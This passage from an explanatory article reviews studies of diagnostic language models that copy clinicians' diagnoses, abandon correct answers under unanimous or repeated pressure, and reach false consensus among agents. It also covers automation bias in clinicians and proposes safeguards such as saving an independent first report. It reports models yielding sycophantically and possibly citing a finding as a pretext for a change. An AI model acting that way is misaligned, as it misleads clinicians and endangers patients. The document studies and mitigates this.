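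*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports similar copying when doctors used a customised version of GPT-4 themselves. In one arm of the trial, doctors pasted in the case along with their own three diagnoses. In the other, the model answered first. The researchers later compared 29 cases from each arm. The model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, and in 3% when the model had. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases respectively.

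The researchers made this comparison after the trial, on a small sample (48% is 14 cases and 3% is one), but the difference is too large to dismiss as chance. The model listed five diagnoses and each doctor listed three, which gave the model more chances to match, but this was true in both arms. When the model went first, the doctors could also read its list before writing their own, which should have increased the overlap.

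Copied next steps can be more dangerous than copied diagnoses, because someone may act on them. Physicians judged that 246 of the misleading steps written by Lopez and colleagues could harm the patient. Over 20 runs, the average variant repeated 58% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, and 32% of those that could lead to death. GPT-4o repeated 90% of the steps that could cause severe harm, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 31%. However, Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps hardly rose after it had seen them, so it would probably have suggested most of that 31% without the clinician's input.

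A doctor has no easy way to notice any of this. The doctor can at least suspect politeness if the model returns "I agree with you", but may take the output for confirmation if it looks like the model's own analysis and repeats the doctor's ideas.

### Ways to limit the influence

Simply telling the model to be independent doesn't work well. Both sets of researchers tried this, and the models still copied. Restrepo and colleagues also found that telling models to prioritize the image over the report made no meaningful difference.

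The surest remedy is to have the model report before it sees any opinion. The clinicians can then influence the report only through clues left in the record. Doctors also need to start a new conversation for each patient, as doctors in the trial were told to do.

The hospital should save this first report where nobody can overwrite it, because the model may abandon a correct answer later in the conversation and the saved copy would preserve its original objection. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) presented false medical claims to five open-weight models. The models adopted the claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the original question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only trials that began with a correct answer. An earlier study by Fanous and colleagues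 found the opposite pattern.

If the clinicians' conclusions appear throughout the notes, the model may not be able to report before seeing them. Lopez and colleagues tested several measures for when the model does see them, including a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning and that it might contain errors. For GPT-5 with reasoning off and Gemini 3 Flash, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to the clinician's misleading reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.0%, slightly above the 70.5% it scored alone. The models still benefited from expert reasoning. Telling the model that its user was an inexperienced clinician had similar effects.

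These measures also cut the share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in more than half the runs, from 24.2% to 1.2%. They were less reliable against potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of those at least once without the added wording, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with it, depending on the version.

This remedy is easy to apply, and a hospital could have its software add the statement that the clinicians are unsure. If clinicians had to add it themselves, they would probably leave it out when it was most needed, since two doctors who have agreed on the wrong diagnosis are unlikely to say they are unsure. But a statement the software adds every time will sometimes be false. This experiment did not test whether the statement still works when the notes show that several doctors agree.

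Another option is to run the model many times and keep only the suggestions that appear in more than half of the runs. With 20 runs, this majority filter cut the average share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, and of severely harmful ones from 41.0% to 9.7%. It also removed 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps. These figures slightly overstate the filter's benefit, because the baseline counts every step that appeared even once in 20 runs, and a doctor who ran the model once would see fewer harmful steps. The filter is good at removing suggestions that come up by chance, but it keeps whatever the model copies every time. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering.

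Longer reasoning before answering helped some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points to misleading reasoning with its own reasoning turned off, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points on its higher settings, where it was also more accurate alone. Qwen3's "thinking" version lost a third as much as the standard one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such pattern, though their losses were small to begin with. GPT-5 also became less likely to accept correct arguments as it reasoned for longer, which is a drawback if clinicians are to discuss the case with it afterwards.

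Of these measures, only having the model report first keeps its opinion independent. The others reduce the damage after the model has seen the clinicians' opinions. A hospital can combine them by saving a report based on the findings, then giving the model the full notes and asking for a second report. If the two differ, the clinicians can see how their opinions changed the report.

### Testing a system with and without the opinions

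A hospital can measure how much clinicians' opinions influence its own system by running the same cases twice, once without the opinions and once with them. It needs cases where later tests have settled the diagnosis. The rest of the input should stay the same, including the wording of the question.

Suppose the hospital tests the model on 500 cases, first alone and then after showing it a wrong opinion shared by two clinicians. Alone, the model is right in 400 cases. After it sees the opinion, 40 of those 400 answers become wrong, which is a correct-to-wrong rate of 10%. Restrepo and colleagues call this measure the negative flip rate, and in their experiment contradictory reports gave GPT-5 a rate of 62%. The hospital should also show the model correct opinions and count how many of its wrong answers become right, though some of these will be copied from the clinicians.

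Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some answers would have changed even without the clinicians' opinions. To allow for this, the hospital can run the cases without the opinions a second time. If 24 of the 400 correct answers become wrong, 6 of the 10 points are ordinary variation and about 4 are due to the clinicians. The hospital can also run the cases with neutral text in place of the opinion. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which tests how patients' beliefs affect nine models, compares four simulated patients who have a belief with two who have none.

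The test needs many cases. With 40 changes among 400 correct answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 13%. With five changes among 48, which is about what 60 cases would provide, it could be from 4% to 22%. Repeating the same 60 cases 20 times makes the result for each case more precise but doesn't show how the model would do on different patients.

The wrong opinions should include real ones from the hospital's records, since invented mistakes may be easier to resist or may fall on easier cases. Two clinicians rarely make the same mistake, so the hospital will probably need to add invented mistakes to have enough cases, and report results for the two groups separately.

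Systems that also take images need a second test, in which the hospital keeps the text and swaps the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Four systems left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. Another answered "yes" whatever the image showed. For a program that predicts risk from the record, the equivalent is Kamran and colleagues' method of counting only the predictions made before the clinicians acted.

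Published results can't replace such a test, partly because the models change so quickly. The newest ones that Lopez and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all released in 2025, and the trial by Everett and colleagues used the older GPT-4. Gemini 3 Pro's losses were much smaller than GPT-4o's, which suggests that later models may be steadier still, but papers from later in 2026 don't settle whether they are. Ping and colleagues used models that were no newer. Two other papers looked at patients' beliefs, and a model might reasonably give more weight to two doctors. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that accuracy fell in all six of its models when a simulated patient held a biased belief, while ordinary conversation made little difference. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?*, a patient's belief in an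 invented disease, "Vorliera syndrome", displaced a correct diagnosis within one turn.

Changing the reasoning setting calls for a new test, just as a new version does. GPT-5's loss ranged from 1.7 to 10.4 points depending on that setting alone, so a hospital that lowered it to save money could make the model's second opinion less independent.

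## Deciding whether the model should change its answer on learning that clinicians agree

After the model makes its first report, the clinicians may tell it what they think. If they agree with each other but not with the model, whether it should change its answer depends largely on how they came to agree.

### What a sound update looks like

Suppose a model estimates from the findings on another breathless patient that a blood clot in the lung is four times as likely as pneumonia. If those are the only possibilities, its probability for the clot is 80%. It then receives diagnoses from three doctors, all of pneumonia. Each diagnosis favours pneumonia by 3 to 1, meaning that a doctor is three times as likely to diagnose pneumonia in a patient who has it as in a patient who has a clot.

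If the doctors judged independently, the model can multiply their odds, which gives 27 to 1 in favour of pneumonia (3 × 3 × 3). The odds of a clot, which started at 4 to 1, fall to 4 to 27, a probability of about 13%. If the second and third doctors just followed the first, there is only one opinion to count. The odds of a clot then fall to 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%, so a clot is still the more likely diagnosis.

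Most real groups fall in between. With errors correlated at 0.5, the three opinions count as about 1.5 independent ones, which would put the probability of a clot at roughly 43%. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a model that starts out more certain.

| Model's first estimate for a clot | Two doctors followed the first | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Three independent judgments |
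|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (4 to 1) | 57% | 43% | 13% |
| 95% (19 to 1) | 86% | 79% | 41% |

Three doctors disagree with the model in every cell, yet the right answer ranges from 13% to 86%. It depends on whether the doctors judged separately and how far the model's first estimate can be trusted, as well as on how many doctors disagree.

How much the model should shift toward the doctors' answer also depends on their evidence. It should shift less if they relied on the same test results it did, because it has already used much of that evidence, and more if one of them examined the patient and noticed something that isn't in the notes.

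### How far three physicians moved the models

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 308 exam-style questions, each with a short case and five possible answers. When a model answered correctly, the researchers told it that one physician, three unanimous physicians or a hospital review committee disagreed. The message either gave a particular wrong answer (the "named" version) or mentioned only the disagreement (the "generic" version). Neither version explained how the physicians had reached their view.

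The table gives the correct-to-wrong rates.

| Who disagreed | GPT-4o, named | GPT-4o, generic | Qwen3.7-plus, generic | Claude Sonnet 5, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 1.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians | 22.0% | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Review committee | 24.1% | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 7 of its 251 correct answers when one physician objected, and 100 when three did. It was the most accurate of the three models when working alone (80.8%, against 75.0% for Qwen3.7-plus and 71.4% for GPT-4o), so a more accurate model is not necessarily more likely to keep its correct answers when physicians disagree.

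A jump this large can be reasonable. In the example above, three independent physicians would shift the odds by 27 to 1, enough to overturn a fairly confident answer, and the models had no way to detect that the researchers had made every physician wrong. But the models responded roughly as if the three had judged independently, which the message never stated.

The experiment also used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so it measured the harm but not how often three physicians who were right would have corrected a model that was wrong.

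The effect almost vanished when the message also said that the current clinical practice guideline supported the model's original diagnosis. GPT-4o then changed at most 1.3% of its correct answers, Qwen3.7-plus at most 0.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5 none. A guideline that really supports a diagnosis is a good reason to keep it, but the models accepted the claim without looking anything up. The researchers tested the claim only when the original answer was correct, and it would probably also make a model keep a wrong answer.

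Other experiments in the paper gave the model a case and one clinician's answer. GPT-4o switched to that answer in 2.0% of disagreements when it came from a medical student and 12.8% when it came from a specialist in the field. Claude Sonnet 5 switched in 3.5% and 14.4%. Rank made less difference to Qwen3.7-plus, which switched in 3.1% and 5.8%. Giving a specialist's answer more weight makes sense. GPT-4o also switched more often for a physician from the United States (6.4% of disagreements) than for one from Cameroon (4.3%) when their answers were the same, which is harder to defend.

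Zhu and colleagues also gave the models an invented record in which the physician had been right in all nine previous cases and the model had been wrong in all nine. GPT-4o then switched in 18.8% of disagreements, up from 5.4% without a record, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 16.6%, up from 4.1%. These rates would look too low if the record were true, since a model that has just been wrong nine times should usually defer to a colleague who has been right every time. A hospital that wants a model to consider clinicians' past accuracy should supply the figures from its own data and not let users type them in, since users could invent them too.

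### Pressure that adds nothing new

Repetition is a cleaner test of whether a model is responding to evidence, because the tenth identical objection gives no more reason to change than the first. In the same paper, GPT-4o received one objection ten times in a row after answering correctly. When the objection was that other physicians all supported the speaker's conclusion, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer at some point in 15.7% of cases, typically around the fifth round. By the tenth round, 86.1% of its answers were correct, down from 100%. The paper didn't test a neutral message for comparison, so part of that fall may be ordinary variation in the model's answers.

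*The Patient Is Always Right?* included a neutral follow-up, in which the simulated patient raised no objection. Models then changed only 1.9% of the diagnoses they had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence. When the patient named a different diagnosis, Gemma-3-27B changed 66.0% of its diagnoses with that rating.

*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested gentler pressure. Ten models diagnosed 897 published cases, then received four increasingly sceptical replies written to sound like a patient's. The first reply expressed only mild confusion, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 change its diagnosis in 56% of cases. After all four replies, it had kept 16.1% of its diagnoses, compared with 38.6% for GPT-4o, 83.3% for GPT-5 and 94.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhu and colleagues report that Xiao and colleagues (2026) also found that repeated pressure can make models abandon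 correct diagnoses.

On a second set of questions, which asked whether a research abstract supported a claim, Kim and colleagues found that every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. By the fourth reply, GPT-5 had dropped 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. This may be partly because the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the OpenAI models tended to settle on "maybe" and stay there. A wrong "maybe" is easy to keep under pressure because it partly agrees with both "yes" and "no".

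These results also cast doubt on the starting odds a model needs for a sound update, meaning the odds that its own answer is right. The models in *The Patient Is Always Right?* rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5, so their ratings did little to distinguish answers they should defend from those they should doubt. A hospital would do better to estimate the model's reliability from its record on similar past cases than to ask the model how sure it is.

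### Accepting correction and yielding to error

A model that never gave in would be easy to make, but it would also reject doctors' valid corrections. Lopez and colleagues tested models with both valid and mistaken corrections. In runs where a model's own list of diagnoses included the right one, they asked it to choose a final diagnosis from the list. A scripted clinician then gave five reasons for a different diagnosis. This was the right one if the model had chosen wrongly, and otherwise a plausible wrong one that was hard to dismiss in the published case discussion.

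The first two columns of figures below are their results. The last two apply those results to an invented hospital to show how many of its objections the model would maintain after the argument. At this hospital, the model disagrees with the clinicians about 300 patients and is right about 100 and wrong about 200.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Right objections left, of 100 | Wrong objections left, of 200 |
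|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3, standard version | 93.5% | 74.6% | 25 | 13 |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 86.4% | 45.7% | 54 | 27 |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 94 | about 146 |
| Qwen3, "thinking" version | 11.9% | 6.6% | 93 | 176 |

GPT-4o accepts every correction, but it also withdraws 97 of the 100 correct objections that could have helped a patient. GPT-5 with reasoning on keeps 94 of those 100, along with almost three quarters of its mistaken objections. Clinicians therefore learn little from its persistence, because they would have to look into about 240 disagreements to find the 94 in which the model was right, a proportion hardly better than before the argument. With reasoning off, GPT-5 keeps 81 objections, of which 54 are correct, but it withdraws the other 46 correct ones.

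None of these settings is clearly the best, because whether a model changes its answer for good reasons matters more than how willing it is to change. Most models had some ability to tell good arguments from bad, since a plausible wrong diagnosis was more persuasive than an implausible one in 20 of the 21 variants. But GPT-4o still gave way 78.5% of the time to diagnoses that an experienced clinician would not have listed.

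Requiring clinicians to give reasons doesn't reliably keep a model from abandoning a right answer. GPT-5 with reasoning off abandoned 16.5% of its right answers when the clinician only asserted a plausible wrong diagnosis, and 45.7% when the clinician gave reasons for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning 73.9% after an assertion alone and 42.9% after an argument. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat an assertion as an expert's verdict, though they didn't test this.

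In the exam-question study, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a justification for each wrong answer, then showed GPT-4o these justifications. The share of its correct answers that it changed to wrong ones rose from 1.2% to 31.2%. When it was shown genuine explanations of the right answer, the share of its wrong answers that it corrected rose from 19.6% to 93.5%. GPT-4o could distinguish true explanations from false ones to some extent, so a discussion with clinicians who are usually right would make it more accurate on average. But when the clinicians were wrong, the model would have dropped almost a third of its correct objections.

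Lopez and colleagues found that the same model abandoned far more of its right answers, probably because they used harder cases and, in that comparison, argued only for the more tempting wrong diagnoses. When real doctors agree on a wrong diagnosis, it is usually a tempting one too.

### What exam questions and scripted physicians leave out

A model may change its answer more readily on a multiple-choice exam, because the right answer is among the options and a model told it is wrong has only four others to consider. Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro kept 81.3% of its free-text diagnoses under pressure but only 49.7% of its yes-no-maybe answers. For GPT-5, the figures were 83.3% and 17.4%. The two sets of questions also differed in subject, so the format may not be the whole reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept fewer of its free-text diagnoses (4.7%) than its yes-no-maybe answers (14.3%),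 but it kept so few of either that the comparison means little.

Other features of the exam questions may have made the models look steadier than they would be on a ward. The questions came from public posts on X, so some may have been in the models' training data. In the named version, the researchers spread the physicians' wrong answers evenly over all four wrong options, including ones that no three doctors would agree on.

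Each physician was represented by a single sentence. Real colleagues mention what they saw, hesitate, and answer questions. A model could ask them whether they had examined the patient separately, which would settle much of the uncertainty in the clot example. It could also learn new facts that gave it a good reason to change its answer. The arguments that Lopez and colleagues used were fuller than this, but shorter and better organised than most of what doctors type during a shift. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold in a hospital. The sharp rise from one physician to three is more likely to hold, since it appeared in all three models, although its size differed greatly between them.

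### False consensus among AI agents

Some diagnostic systems run several copies of a language model as "agents", which play different specialists, discuss the case and settle on an answer. These groups can also reach poor agreements, so adding their opinions is not a reliable remedy when the human doctors' agreement misleads a model.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, used an automated checker to examine 14,400 runs of six such systems. In 98.4% of the runs, agents at some point repeated earlier views when they should have gone back to the evidence. In 28.8%, the final answer relied on an agent's title, such as "radiologist", instead of evidence. In 5.1%, a wrong majority overrode a correct minority. In one of those cases, an agent correctly reported that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but the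 system adopted the view of the two agents that called them normal.

When the researchers compared the checker with medical experts, its false alarms outnumbered the real faults it missed, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. Correct minorities lost more often as discussion went on, in about 4% of first attempts at a summary and 17% to 19% of those in later rounds. The cases that needed later rounds were probably harder, which may explain part of the rise.

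*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that agents agree more after consulting one another, but that their agreement becomes a worse guide to which cases a human should decide. The same problem arises when a second and third doctor follow the first. A hospital that uses several agents should record their votes before they consult one another.

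*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI answers to each medical exam question, all given without discussion. All eight matched on 55% to 59% of questions, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it documents that contradicted the answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong ones and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

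This is the best evidence that a model should revise its answer in response to evidence rather than instructions or disagreement. It doesn't justify automatic revision, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. Of 1,000 unanimous answers with 134 wrong, revising at those rates would overturn about 19 to 36 wrong answers and 29 to 48 right ones. A change of this kind is a good reason for a person to review the case.

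### Keeping the first report beside the revision

A hospital could handle revisions in five steps:

1. The hospital saves the first report unaltered, with a list of the findings the model had received.
2. The clinicians give the model their opinions. They state what each of them had seen and whether they knew the others' views.
3. The model writes any revision as a separate report, which must name the new finding that caused the change and say where it is in the record. A finding that the model had received but overlooked also qualifies.
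4. A clinician checks that the finding exists.
5. If the model can't name one, the first report stands, with a note that the clinicians disagree.

For the patient with the suspected clot, the record might look like this.

| | Leading diagnosis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Blood clot | Sudden breathlessness, fast pulse, recent surgery |
| Revision the hospital should accept | Pneumonia | A later scan of the lung arteries shows no clot |
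| Revision the hospital should reject | Pneumonia | Three doctors have diagnosed pneumonia |

In the third row, the model leaves the doctors' opinions out of its answer because the doctors already know them and would be likely to count them twice if the model included them. The drawback is that the answer can omit real evidence. If the three doctors judged independently, their agreement ought to lower the chance of a clot to 13%, and the model isn't allowed to say so.

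In the example, the correct combined odds are 27 to 4 in favour of pneumonia, or 87%. If the model reports that figure and the clinicians mistake it for an independent opinion, they will combine it with their own 27 to 1 and so count their opinions twice. They will get about 182 to 1, or 99.5%, and will probably see no need for the scan. If the model reports only its original 4 to 1 for a clot, they can combine it with their own odds and get 87%. This applies only where people, or a rule, will combine the model's report with the clinicians' opinions. A model that makes the final decision alone should include those opinions itself.

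Parts of this procedure have experimental support. Models copy less when they give their own answer first, they change correct answers when a group objects without giving reasons, and they abandon wrong answers more often than right ones when shown contradicting evidence. Zhu, Gu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat an answer as unreliable if it changes between rounds without new information about the case, and to look at the votes and dissenting arguments behind a consensus. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's opinion first if the model tends to conform.

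None of these studies tested the two-report record, and the requirement to name a finding is an inference from their results. The main weakness of this requirement is that a model might change its answer because the clinicians agree, then cite a finding as a pretext. GPT-4o wrote persuasive justifications for wrong answers whenever researchers asked for them, and the audit of AI agents found unsupported observations in 16.6% of runs. A clinician who checks the record will catch an invented finding, but won't be able to tell if a real finding had nothing to do with the change.

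The hospital can test for that by giving the model the original findings and the new scan result in a new conversation, without anybody's opinion. If the model now ranks pneumonia above the clot, the scan was enough to change its answer. If it still ranks the clot first, the doctors' opinions probably made the difference.

A new conversation may also make it easier to correct a model that tends to keep its wrong answers. When GPT-4o had answered wrongly and a physician told it the right answer without giving reasons, it accepted the correction in 19.6% of 92 cases. When Zhu and colleagues presented both answers without saying which was the model's own, it chose the right one in 34.8%.

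## Deciding when clinicians see the model's report

Saving the model's first report also lets the hospital choose when to show it to clinicians. Even if the model finishes before any clinician opens the case, the hospital can hide the report until the clinicians have recorded their own opinions.

| When clinicians see the report | What this can prevent | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Before they look at the case | Delay in an emergency, and overlooking what the model found | They may look mainly for evidence that fits the report |
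| Alongside the images or notes | Overlooking what the model found | They may adopt its answer, and nobody will know what they would have thought alone |
| After they have recorded an opinion | Copying the model | They may defend what they wrote, even if the model is right |

Seeing the model's report first can affect how doctors interpret the evidence that follows. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified invented patients as either highly sensitive to a treatment or not. Physicians then treated the patients and saw the results. Both groups of patients responded alike, but the physicians still struggled to learn that the AI was wrong.

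### How strongly wrong suggestions influence clinicians

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. The grades were BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do after a mammogram. The researchers chose the system's suggestions so that the first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

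| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The least experienced were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. If clinicians responded the same way to AI-only flags, they would recall patients needlessly.

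The table overstates the harm of wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions instead of unaided reading. If the very experienced radiologists would have been right 65% of the time on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

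Clinicians follow wrong advice from people too. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

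Both groups did much worse with inaccurate advice, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at resisting it when it was wrong. So a hospital shouldn't assume that clinicians who say they distrust AI won't be misled by its mistakes. It also has similar reasons to hide a colleague's opinion and the model's from a second reader.

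Individuals varied widely. About 28% of the radiologists rejected the inaccurate advice both times, and about 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other physicians, the figures were 17% and 42%. Each physician saw only two such cases, so some of those who were wrong twice may have found the X-rays difficult rather than been misled by the advice.

The experiment had no group without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

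### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can generate fluent arguments for its answer, and doctors can usually choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

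That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. For the accuracy of the physicians' leading diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If both did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger. But every physician had access to the model, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

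*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a test of whether warnings help. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training could see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

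The warnings may work less well in a hospital. Other models can probably spot an error a researcher planted more easily than one a model made naturally, because models from different families often make the same mistakes. When they share a mistake, the light could be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answers, including its own errors, in one of three formats.

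| What the radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically clear. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. The radiologists who saw a list of alternatives were the most likely to give the model's wrong leading diagnosis.

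GPT-4 made errors on different cases in different formats, though, and its leading diagnosis was right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80%) than in the ranked list (65%). In cases where its correctness was the same in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. Much of the apparent benefit of the reasoning format may therefore have come from GPT-4's more accurate diagnoses.

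A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a model may not have followed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a model that made suggestions while doctors were still talking to a simulated patient. The doctors' diagnoses matched the model's wrong suggestions in 56.9% of cases when the doctors could see the suggestions and 40.4% when they couldn't. Most of the matches would probably have happened anyway, and chance could explain the difference between the two rates.

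Experience seems to protect doctors from persuasive but wrong explanations. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. When a language model explained the AI's answer, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the answer was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. On a harder task, wrong suggestions made little difference to 153 primary care physicians, while 320 medical students relied on the AI more. But the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so wrong suggestions could not have lowered their accuracy much.

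In the newer experiments, a mostly accurate model often helps more than it harms, and the format of its answer may matter. But neither training in AI nor the freedom to ignore the model was enough to prevent the harm. Read alone, the older experiments could give the impression that clinicians simply do what a machine tells them.

### Experiments that changed the order

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates with the X-rays. The other eight recorded their decisions first, then saw the estimates and could change their minds.

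| | Saw the AI from the start | Recorded decisions first |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings reported, of those the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy overall | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The two rows that separate right from wrong AI advice cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because those have the most reliable answers. Radiologists who recorded their decisions before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance in a study of 19 people. The order mattered least for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, the two groups reported it 67% and 65% of the time.

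*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, published in *Management Science*, gives stronger support for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's report. Physicians made diagnoses with no AI advice, with advice shown alongside the clinical information, or with advice shown after an initial diagnosis. Those who saw the advice after an initial diagnosis did best, and those who received none did worst. Physicians who committed first were better at telling right advice from wrong, and benefited more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. However, all the physicians had to think aloud, which may have made them consider the advice more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

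Xu and colleagues found no difference in final accuracy between physicians who saw the AI's output first and those who answered first. But when physicians saw the output first with a language model's explanation, the share who were right only on cases the AI got right rose by 19 percentage points. They interpret this as greater deference. The measure is rough, because each physician saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong, and the cases were so hard that many physicians would have gotten those wrong without copying the AI.

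Everett and colleagues also scored the answers of the 70 physicians in their trial. The 27 who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and the 43 who saw it second scored 82%. The difference was not significant, and its plausible range runs from 1.7 points in favour of seeing the opinion second to 7.6 points in favour of seeing it first. They had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

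The 75% reported for doctors without AI comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who later saw the model's opinion. Nobody in the trial reconsidered a case without AI, so part of the rise from 75% to 82% may come simply from taking a second look.

The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (plausible range 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score most likely to affect a patient's care. But this doesn't show that doctors should see the model's opinion first, because the model often copied the answers of doctors who went first. In a fairer test, the model would write its report from the case alone, and the doctor would see it only after answering.

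### When a second reader sees an AI's first reading

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how unblinded second readers respond when the first reader is an AI. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the first reader's marks on every case. The first reader was a radiologist for about half of the cases and an AI for the rest, and the researchers told the second readers which it was in half of the cases.

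Final decisions were right for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI raised more false alarms, and the second readers didn't remove them all. Sensitivity was also lower with the AI first, at 85.2% compared with 90.7%.

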